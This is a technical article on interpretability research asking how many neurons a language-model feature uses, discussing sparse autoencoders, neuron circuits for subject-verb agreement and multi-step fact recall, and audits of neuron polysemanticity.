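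No single neuron does the same job as the Arabic script feature. The researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example in Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic accounts for a small fraction of its activity. The researchers describe the resemblance between the neuron and the feature as minimal. The same neuron is the best match for their Hebrew feature, with a correlation of 0.1. For a feature that detects base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the best neuron has a correlation of 0.18.

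In the Arabic feature's column, 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. Because the column has length 1, these neurons hold at least 27% of the squared weight. A random direction over 512 neurons would have only about 12 weights that large, so the feature is more concentrated than a random direction. But we can't tell from this count how much of the squared weight the largest few weights hold. The top three could hold up to 76%, in which case the feature would have a few neurons with large weights and many with small ones.

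Those three largest weights are all negative. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so a negative weight means the neuron is less active on Arabic than usual. A neuron that responds to ordinary English would behave like this. Few people would list it among the neurons that represent Arabic, although its inactivity is some evidence that the text isn't English. Part of the apparent spread may therefore come from neurons that respond to other things and are less active when the text is in Arabic.

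### How many features line up with one neuron?

Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues and summarised his results in a comment published alongside it. He measured how widely the features in a whole dictionary were spread over the 2,048 GELU neurons of a one-layer model. About 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The remaining 92% were dense, meaning spread over many neurons, which surprised him.

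Nanda counted a feature as dense if its ten largest neuron weights made up less than 35% of the total squared weight. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, they would make up about 5%. The dense group can therefore range from features whose weights are spread almost as evenly as in a random direction to features just under the 35% cutoff. Near the cutoff, the part of the direction on the top ten neurons has a cosine of about 0.59 with the full direction, which may be enough to detect the feature.

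He also measured the kurtosis of each column, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For weights that average zero, the participation ratio is the number of neurons divided by the kurtosis. Almost every feature had a higher kurtosis than a random direction, so the features were more concentrated than they would be by chance, even though most were dense.

Nanda left out the features that were almost never active. Templeton, Batson and Henighan report in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* that the decoder columns of such features were indistinguishable from random vectors. Most features in very wide autoencoders are of this kind, so including them would make almost any model seem to spread its features over many neurons.

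Later work treats this spread as normal. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda say that interpretable features are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons", and that this makes circuits through MLP layers harder to trace.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

Five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, an OpenAI project had already made single neurons look unpromising. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates a neuron, a model used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a text, and a score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations (InfoQ, 2023). The researchers calculated this score as a correlation, using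 a mixture of random text and the text that activated the neuron most strongly.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI also reported that just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting.

A low score can result from a problem with the neuron, the explanation or the predictions. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, so some neurons must have been easier to understand than their scores implied. According to Hindustan Times, a later audit of the same model by Cammarata put the share of neurons with one main meaning at about 70%, though it used a different standard.

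High scores could also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all the texts that fit their explanations and to no others, and found high error rates even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. In any case, the 1.7% figure concerns only short descriptions of neurons. A neuron could be hard to describe because it contributes slightly to hundreds of features, because it belongs to a few small groups of neurons, or because it detects one thing that English has no word for.

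### How much of the spread comes from the method?

The autoencoder's loss has no penalty for using many neurons, and it rewards merging features, which can spread them over more neurons.

Suppose the model represents the word "the" with neuron 1 and mathematical text with neuron 2, and both features are present at strength 1. If a dictionary has a separate entry for each feature, the total strength penalized is 2. If it has one entry for "the in mathematical text", in the direction (0.71, 0.71), a strength of 1.41 reconstructs the same activations. Merging the features cuts the penalty by 29% and doubles the number of neurons in the entry. More generally, merging j such features that use k neurons each reduces the total strength from j to √j, and the merged entry uses j × k neurons.

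Bricken and colleagues found entries of this kind in one of their larger dictionaries, where more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They acknowledge that the penalty may be partly responsible, but they suspect that the model itself also represents some of these combinations. Separate features for "the" and for mathematics could only add their effects on the next token, whereas a single feature for "the" in mathematical text can make a sharper prediction, such as "denominator".

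The number of neurons a feature appears to use also depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64. With 4,096 features there were three, including one for single digits and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. Researchers call this feature splitting. If base64 consisted of ten narrow features on three neurons each, with no neurons in common, the single base64 feature in the smallest dictionary would be roughly their average and would use 30 neurons.

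A related fault is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific one applies. The specific feature's direction then has to include the general feature's neurons as well as its own. This may have happened to the Arabic feature, which doesn't respond to the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). A different Arabic feature responds in exactly those places. If the second feature has absorbed the first, a count of neurons for "al-" would include all the neurons for Arabic in general.

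The autoencoder is also trained to reproduce activity that doesn't affect the model's output. The one-layer model's 512 neurons write to a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. For the same reason, any change a feature makes to the output through all 512 neurons could also be made with suitable weights on 128 or fewer. The feature's decoder column describes which neurons change together when the feature is present, and there may be many more of these than its effect on the output requires.

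These effects all tend to make features look more spread out than they are. The remaining reconstruction error could hide features of either kind. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions from the 4,096-feature dictionary, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, reduced this to 5.5%. These percentages may understate the loss because they are relative to a model with no working MLP layer, and training a new transformer with a small MLP layer gave similarly good percentages.

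Some of the error is systematic. If a feature with true strength s is present alone, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder estimates its strength as s − λ/2, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, so the estimate is always too low. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the architecture to reduce the penalty's side effects. This bias scales down a feature's effect on all its neurons by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the count of neurons per feature, but the count is affected when the dictionary misses a rare feature on two neurons and leaves it out of the statistics.

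### Do two training runs find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that training a dictionary again from a different random start often produces a different list of features. If the dictionary listed the features that the model really uses, the two lists should be much the same. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred with a different random seed. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

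*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of learned dictionaries. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, and found that the stable features account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They aren't pure noise, though, because groups of them cover the same small subspace in every run, even though each run divides it up differently.

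This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but it makes neuron counts less reliable. If two features use one neuron each, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), another run might describe the same plane with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and each feature would then seem to use two neurons. Similarly, five features that each use three separate neurons could turn into five that each use all 15. They could not turn into features that use 300, so if the subspaces are small, this instability alone can't make a code that uses small groups of neurons look like one that uses hundreds. Counting neurons only for the stable features would avoid the problem.

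Defenders can also point to agreement between separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. The Arabic features in the two dictionaries had a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. An artefact of one training run would be unlikely to recur so closely in another model, but a bias shared by both autoencoders, such as the incentive to merge features, could recur every time.

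Newer methods make the dictionaries more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder column to be 1, which improved agreement between runs for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a search that finds the few dictionary entries that best explain each activation vector. On artificial data with known features, this recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly, even when some features were much more common than others. It also gave more consistent dictionaries on real vision and language models.

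Bricken and colleagues had avoided searches of this type because they worried that a method that strong could recover features the model itself cannot read. A simple encoder is closer to what the model can do, even if it is less reliable.

### A small model, and the wrong coordinates

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* is also an unusual place to look for small groups of neurons, because it has only 512 neurons in total. Even the smallest Pythia model has 12,288, and Gurnee and colleagues found one there that is almost alone in responding to French. A language that makes up 0.13% of the text is unlikely to have its own neuron in a model with so few.

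The model's single layer also matters. One theoretical argument for small groups is that a circuit spread over much of a layer lets in noise, which later layers pass on and amplify. A one-layer model has no later MLP layers, so a broad code avoids this problem. Bricken and colleagues chose the model because it took little compute to train and its features affect the output almost linearly, and they acknowledge that this choice may make the results less likely to hold for deeper models.

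Dictionaries for larger models often can't show how many neurons a feature uses, because many of them describe the residual stream or the MLP output instead of neuron activations. For example, Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the residual stream at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, and its directions can't be read as lists of neuron weights. One could compare a feature's direction with every neuron's output vector, but nearly all of the vectors would overlap with it slightly by chance, so the feature would again seem to involve the whole layer.

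Researchers can avoid relying on a dictionary for neuron counts by comparing how many neurons and how many dictionary features are needed to explain the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for circuits and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

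## How many neurons does a model need to carry out one computation?

Arora and colleagues start from something a model does, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for a small set of units that can do it without the rest. They call these units and the connections among them a circuit. The units can be neurons, dictionary features or coordinates of the MLP output, so the same procedure gives a count for each, and the counts can be compared.

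### Keep some neurons and average the rest

The main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The model reads the start of a sentence and should prefer the verb form that matches the subject. Each sentence in the four tasks has a counterpart with a singular subject instead of a plural one, or vice versa.

| Sentence | Verb | Partner | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
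| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each task, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to score every neuron's effect on the choice of verb. They kept the k neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and ran the model on 40 new pairs. They measured the model's preference as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities.)

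Two ratios describe how good a circuit is. If P stands for the average preference, then

faithfulness = (P(circuit only) − P(nothing)) / (P(everything) − P(nothing))

completeness = (P(everything but the circuit) − P(nothing)) / (P(everything) − P(nothing))

The words in brackets name the neurons that keep their real activations while the rest stay at their averages. Suppose the preference is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.2 with every neuron at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, completeness is 0.2/3.8, or 0.05. The best scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

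With the best scoring method tested, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, and "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens long, including a marker at the start. If each neuron counts once per token, 200 is about one in 14,000 of the available units.

The averages make the task easier because they come from the same kind of sentence, so they preserve what all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons only have to supply what differs between a singular and a plural subject. The attention layers also keep running, and they carry information from "secretaries" to the end of the sentence.

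Circuits made from coordinates of the MLP output, which is not a privileged basis, had to be about a hundred times larger to do as well as circuits made from neurons. A few neurons score far higher than the rest, so a small set captures most of the effect, which helps explain the difference. The high-scoring neurons are also spread across the model's layers, while the high-scoring coordinates of the MLP output are concentrated in the last two.

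### Why the scoring method changes the count

The most direct way to score a neuron is to replace its activation with the one from the partner sentence and see how much the preference changes. With more than two million units, that would take more than two million runs of the model for a single sentence. Researchers therefore estimate the effect with a gradient, which says how quickly the preference changes as the activation changes:

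score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons, but a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change. For example, when the gate of a gated neuron receives an input of −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum and its slope is zero. The gradients for earlier neurons then leave out any effect they have through this gate, although a larger change to the gate's input would change the result.

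Integrated gradients, which most earlier work on circuits used, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which requires ten backward passes. The estimate is still imprecise, and gradients become noisier in deep models. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

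A noisy score makes a circuit look larger because the procedure adds neurons in order of their scores. If unimportant neurons score too high, an important one may rank only 600th, and the circuit then has to include all 599 neurons above it.

Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass. RelP runs the model normally but computes the gradients through a simplified version of it. In the formula for SiLU, RelP treats the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as a constant. At z = −1.28 the constant is 0.22, so RelP credits the gate's input with −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the same value SiLU returns. RelP also holds constant the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer.

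RelP also halves the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies its gate by its up factor, to avoid counting the activation twice. When the gate's input is 2 and the up factor is 3, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Without the halving, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 5.28 for each, or twice the activation in total. A path through ten such layers would then get about a thousand times too much credit.

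In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) checked the estimates against actual replacements, using sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for scores from ordinary gradients and 0.956 for scores from RelP. But on subject-verb agreement in the smallest Pythia model, which has only six layers, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients. In a benchmark that Arora and colleagues ran on larger components of Llama 3.1, such as whole MLP layers, RelP's average score tied with that of a method based on ordinary gradients.

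For the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, however, switching to RelP cut the circuit to about 200 neurons and closed the gap with sparse autoencoders. RelP helped the autoencoders trained on MLP outputs only slightly, and those trained on the residual stream not at all. Much of the apparent advantage of dictionary features had therefore come from how researchers scored the neurons. This also means 200 is an upper limit on the number needed, since a better ranking might find a smaller set that does equally well.

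### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Matched sentence pairs specify exactly which difference the scoring method should measure, but nobody has a list of such pairs for most behaviours. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring without pairs, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. With integrated gradients, neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP made the neuron circuits smaller still. The same was true when they set the excluded neurons to zero instead of to their averages. They still used the pairs to evaluate the finished circuits.

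They also tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Circuits of neurons were again about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, and were close in size to circuits of dictionary features. Enlarging the dictionary for the 2B model from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference.

The comparison favored the dictionaries in one respect. Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an autoencoder's whole reconstruction error as a single unit, and a circuit of neurons has no such error.

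Dictionaries can still do better than neurons in other tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs of the units that influence an output, for 30 prompts, and calculated how much of the influence passed through the chosen units and how much through the error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the influence than the same number of neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not. They conclude that neurons perform as well as learned features only in some settings, although the neuron graphs were still useful for finding circuits.

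The two kinds of circuit also overlap. In the last third of the layers, for all but one transcoder, at least 40% of the transcoder features in such graphs had nearly the same weights as a single neuron. Comparing neurons with learned features in these layers therefore largely means comparing neurons with near-copies of neurons. In early layers, the share of such features was at most a third.

### From Dallas to Austin

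Agreement needs little more than one piece of information about the subject. A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" needs at least two steps, because the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 50 questions of this form in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of the model trained to answer users. (How models recall facts about named subjects in general is the topic of a later section.)

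For each question, they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits, except for 12 neurons that are active on nearly everything. This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with especially clear automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
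| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found by using a learned dictionary on a different model. Arora and colleagues knew of that result when they sorted the neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had sorted them blind.

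Few of the neurons are dedicated to the concept their group is named after. According to the descriptions, one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons for saying Austin responds to words ending in "un". We would expect this from a small-group code, but also if the model built "Dallas" out of broader features, such as "large city in Texas", that each have a neuron.

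Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering them, which means multiplying the activations of a group's neurons by a chosen number, here between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer to the Dallas question in the way their labels suggest. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the State group did not change the top answer.

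They then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by various numbers from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. Changing this one neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the questions.

These experiments show that a few neurons can control a step, but not that the step uses only those neurons. Arora and colleagues chose the multiplier separately for each group, and a multiplier of 4 or −4 pushes a neuron well outside its usual range for that question. Two neurons amplified this strongly can outweigh fifty others that carry the same information at normal strength.

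In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the sorting. They divided the neurons from all the questions into 64 groups, based on which words of the question drive each neuron and which answers it promotes. Then they set each group's activations to zero, which is a milder intervention than multiplying them by −4 and a better test of whether the model needs the group.

Removing most groups on their own made little difference. But without a group that promotes the first token of a capital's name, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Austin was still the most likely answer, so other neurons or the attention layers must also carry some of the information that the city is in Texas.

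An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested even fewer neurons. It compared a prompt about Dallas with one about San Francisco, ranked neurons by the same kind of score, and copied the top neurons' activations from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas one. In 9 of 12 runs, the model came to prefer "Sacramento" to "Austin". In the last eight of the model's 26 layers, as few as five neurons could be enough to cause this switch. Copying the activations of random neurons had almost no effect.

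The sample is very small, because all 12 runs use the same pair of prompts with different experimental settings. Changes in the early layers had a negligible effect, so the five neurons probably promote the word "Sacramento" instead of working out which state San Francisco is in. A search for the most influential of more than 200,000 neurons will also find some powerful ones, however the model represents states. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, by contrast, changing as many as 2,000 neurons did not overcome a refusal to answer.

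### From neurons per task to neurons per feature

The 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement cover the whole computation, so some of them detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others make one verb form more likely than another.

Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a circuit for the task with "The secretaries near the cars", and they list its 100 highest-scoring units. The list contains 91 different neurons, because some neurons appear on more than one token.

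| Token | Units among the top 100 | What they mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| secretaries (the subject) | 14 | Register whether the noun is plural |
| near | 4 | Register whether the noun is plural |
| cars (just before the verb) | 82 | Prepare the form of the verb |

The 14 units on the subject are spread over nine layers, from layer 12 to layer 25, and no layer has more than three. The three strongest units account for 42% of the combined score of all 14. One of the three, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages.

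If a feature is a direction in the activations of one layer, as in the first section, then "plural subject" has a core of one to three neurons in each layer where it appears. Each of these layers probably also has lower-scoring neurons that a longer list would include, because the scores fall off gradually and the list stops at an arbitrary point.

It is harder to tell how many features the 82 units before the verb represent. More than half (46) are in the last three layers, and different units respond to the pronoun "it", the position before a form of "be", third-person plural pronouns, and non-English plural verbs. Each of these gives some reason to expect "have" or "has". The units look more like many features that bear on one decision than like one feature spread over 82 neurons.

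For the Dallas question, each step probably uses between about four and 43 neurons. The 23 neurons with clear descriptions average about four per group, while sharing all 257 neurons equally among the six steps would give about 43 per step, spread over many layers. The true number is probably higher than four because some neurons may take part in a step without having a clear description, and lower than 43 because some of the 257 must deal with other matters, such as the format of the answer. In the follow-up, the last eight tokens were often not enough to explain why a neuron was active, except in the first three layers. This is a reason to expect poor descriptions, because people usually describe neurons from the text immediately around their strongest activations.

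Arora and colleagues got a more exact count using arithmetic. They asked the model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 combinations in all, and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron pole by AUC and kept those at or above 0.8, or at or below 0.2 for poles that work in the opposite direction. Each of the ten last digits had between 2 and 11 such poles, with an average of 4.8.

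Sums ending in 7 have five poles in four layers, the best of which separates these sums from all others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. Some neurons contribute to two neighbouring digits. Neuron 3964 in layer 20 contributes when the sum ends in 6 or 7, and neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes to a final 7 when its activation is negative and, more weakly, to a final 6 when it is positive. The same search found no neurons that passed for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no obvious use in decimal addition, so the results for final digits are unlikely to be due to chance.

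This is close to the small-group code of the first section, although the criterion only finds neurons that individually distinguish the digits well. It would miss a neuron that contributed slightly more to sums ending in 7 than to other sums, even if hundreds of neurons did the same.

Features that represent something general about the text seem to use more neurons. When the researchers asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons that strongly indicated the language, or tens per language, but only tens in total that indicated the concept, such as "hot", or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. No single neuron controlled the language of the answer. This agrees with the theoretical suggestion that a feature should occupy more neurons if many later computations use it. But there were only six prompts in each language, and some of the neurons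 may respond to a particular word in the prompts. One on the German list apparently responds to "Ant", the beginning of *Antwort* ("answer").

The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 incoming connections per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 80% on the agreement tasks. We can't tell from the number of connections whether a neuron with 100 inputs is combining many features that each use a few neurons or reading one feature that uses many.

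### Could backup neurons make a circuit look too small?

Networks often contain redundant components. In the first section's example, neurons A, B and C all carry "Arabic text". A circuit that contains only A would have perfect faithfulness, and a researcher who stopped there would count one neuron instead of three. In some networks, when one component fails, a later one that had been doing little becomes more active and compensates. A score computed on the intact model could easily miss such a component.

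Completeness checks for this. If the circuit contains only A, then setting A to its average leaves B and C running, and the preference hardly changes. Completeness is then close to 1, the worst score. Components outside the circuit that repair the damage would also raise the score. In the agreement experiment, completeness was close to 0 at about 200 neurons, so the neurons outside the circuit could not produce the preference on their own, with or without repair. Because a complete circuit must also include spare copies, the number of neurons that would be enough to choose the verb may be well below 200.

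The same two measures make it unlikely that a code spread across many other neurons also matters for this task. If hundreds of other neurons each carried a little information about the subject's number, and that information mattered in combination, replacing their activations with averages would lower faithfulness, and leaving them active would raise completeness.

This argument has some gaps. Both measures compare averages over all the test sentences, so a circuit could overshoot on some, fall short on others, and still score 1. Neurons outside the circuit can also cancel each other, with some favouring the right verb and others the wrong one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses the same two measures, notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the excluded neurons work against the behaviour on balance. Using separate test pairs guards against choosing neurons by luck, but the 40 test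 pairs follow the same templates as the 300 used for scoring, so a neuron that responds to plurals only in questions, say, would not be counted.

The evidence for the Dallas question is weaker on this point because the 257 neurons are only those above a threshold. A hundred neurons that each contributed 0.1% would all fall below it, despite contributing 10% together. The follow-up found that most groups could be set to zero with little effect, which could mean either that those groups are unimportant or that others compensate for their loss. Setting several groups to zero together would help distinguish these explanations.

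## Does a single neuron mix unrelated concepts?

If features sit on small groups of neurons, most neurons should belong to several groups. Each neuron in the four-neuron code of the first section had three meanings, which didn't have to be related, so a layer that uses such a code should be full of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. In October and November 2026, three groups of researchers looked for these neurons in current language models and found few. Cammarata looked mainly at the texts that activate a neuron. Goodfire's researchers looked mainly at the neurons that drive it and those that use its output, and two researchers at Anthropic looked mainly at what it adds to the residual stream.

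### Cammarata's audit

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with a few small, related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls these figures preliminary. When he examined some smaller sets more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons seem to mix fewer concepts than they do. A neuron that responds to French recipes when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two units with one concept each, although the neuron itself mixes two unrelated concepts. If 90% of poles had one main concept, and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main concept on each side, but those two concepts could still be unrelated.

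The same researcher's figure for GPT-2 XL, the older model that OpenAI studied in 2023, is lower. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between this figure and 90%. But the two models differ in size and age, and GPT-2 XL's neurons aren't gated and have almost no negative side.

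### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixing recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and may later extend to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

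Goh, Cammarata and colleagues had already described the idea in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Cammarata has since watched neurons develop during training, and says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

Superposition predicts that nearly all pairs of concepts sharing a neuron will be unrelated, because the second concept only has to avoid interfering with the first and there are thousands to choose from. Recursive generalization predicts that the second concept will be related to the first and appear later in training. The audit fits recursive generalization better, since it found more poles with two related jobs than poles that might be arbitrary mixtures.

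But people are good at finding relations once they know what they are trying to connect. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Cammarata's essay quotes its account of a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr", and the translated Bengali also contained "pr".

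The base64 is better evidence than the Bengali, because it decodes in only one way. A translator can choose among several words, and many English words start with "pr". If 2% of the words in a translation start with "pr", a 35-word passage has about an even chance of containing at least one. The Bengali would be more convincing if the neuron responded only to the words whose translations contain "pr".

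A control could show how much of the audit's result comes from this kind of generosity. For neurons with two jobs, the jobs would be shuffled so that every pair combines jobs from different neurons. People who don't know which pairs are real would then judge whether the jobs in each real or shuffled pair are related. If they find a relation in 80% of the real pairs but only 5% of the shuffled ones, the relations are mostly genuine. If they find one in 70% of the shuffled pairs, a "related" label is weak evidence that a neuron's two jobs belong together.

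### How the threshold changes the count

Cammarata says the 90% depends on where you set the thresholds, including how weak an activation to consider. He describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In his experience, looking at weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a legible neuron illegible.

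Researchers also choose whether to define "strong" by percentile or relative to the neuron's maximum. Suppose a researcher records a neuron on 10 million tokens and examines the top 0.1%, which is 10,000 tokens. If the neuron is active on only 1,000 tokens, it is inactive on nine tenths of the examples, and these will look like random text. If it is active on 500,000 tokens, the examples cover only 2% of them and could miss a second concept the neuron responds to.

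A single outlier can distort a cutoff based on a neuron's maximum activation. If most of the neuron's strong activations are around 10 but one odd token produces 40, a cutoff at half the maximum leaves only that token. Cammarata is "somewhat against" using one standard for all neurons, since their natural ranges differ. Using a separate threshold for each neuron is reasonable when studying one neuron, but it makes a percentage hard to interpret, because each threshold could end up wherever that neuron looks cleanest.

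The tools can also make a neuron seem to mix more unrelated concepts than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool covered only the text before each activation, so it didn't show what those cases had in common.

It is also unclear what counts as "one thing". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one concept or two. Cammarata doesn't think the answer matters much. He included an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he thinks why two things share a neuron is much more important than the total.

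### Sorting a neuron's activity into modes

Tigges and colleagues tried to rely less on whether texts seem related to a reader. When a neuron is active, some earlier neurons have driven it and some later neurons use its output. The researchers traced these connections for the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to get a small circuit around the neuron for each activation. They then grouped similar circuits into clusters they call modes.

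Suppose a neuron is active on both "Denver" and "Aspen". If the same earlier neurons drive it both times and it affects the same later neurons, the two activations belong to one mode. If it is also active on "aspen" in an article about trees, different earlier neurons would probably drive it there, and that activation would belong to a second mode. The grouping depends on how the model computes each activation, so people only have to describe the groups afterwards.

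Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far larger causal effects than the others. The rest had a small number of modes. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that their result is "not that every neuron means one thing".

One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. This mixture may not be arbitrary, since it is easy to think of at least two connections. Eastern Colorado has many tornadoes, and both words end in "ado". If the link is the weather, the neuron might also respond weakly to hail or to Kansas. If it is the spelling, the neuron might respond to "avocado" and "desperado". If it responds to neither pair, both explanations are wrong.

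Rare modes also matter because one would expect to find a small-group code in them. Suppose a neuron helps represent 20 features. The main one appears on one token in 1,000, and each of the other 19 appears on one token in a million. In a million tokens, the main feature accounts for 1,000 of the neuron's 1,019 activations, or 98%. If those 1,000 activations have similar effects, the neuron has one dominant mode, even though it helps represent 20 features. In a sample of 500 activations, about nine would come from the other 19 features, usually no more than one from each, so they would look like noise.

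A finding that most neurons have one dominant mode shows what they do most of the time. It is weaker evidence about how many features they serve, because features that rarely occur cause the least interference when put in superposition.

Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines, which is useful because a clustering method may find a few groups in almost anything, including directions with no special role in the model. But a neuron can mix far fewer features than a random direction does and still be part of a small-group code. In the first section's example of 100,000 features on three neurons each, a neuron is used by 30 features, whereas a random direction mixes all 100,000. A clear difference between neurons and random directions would therefore show only that features line up with the neuron axes to some extent. That would be evidence against a broad code in arbitrary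 directions, but not against small groups.

### Does the router do some of the sorting?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which groups of neurons, called experts, process each token. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, that expert's neurons will be active mostly on code, even if they would also respond to other text.

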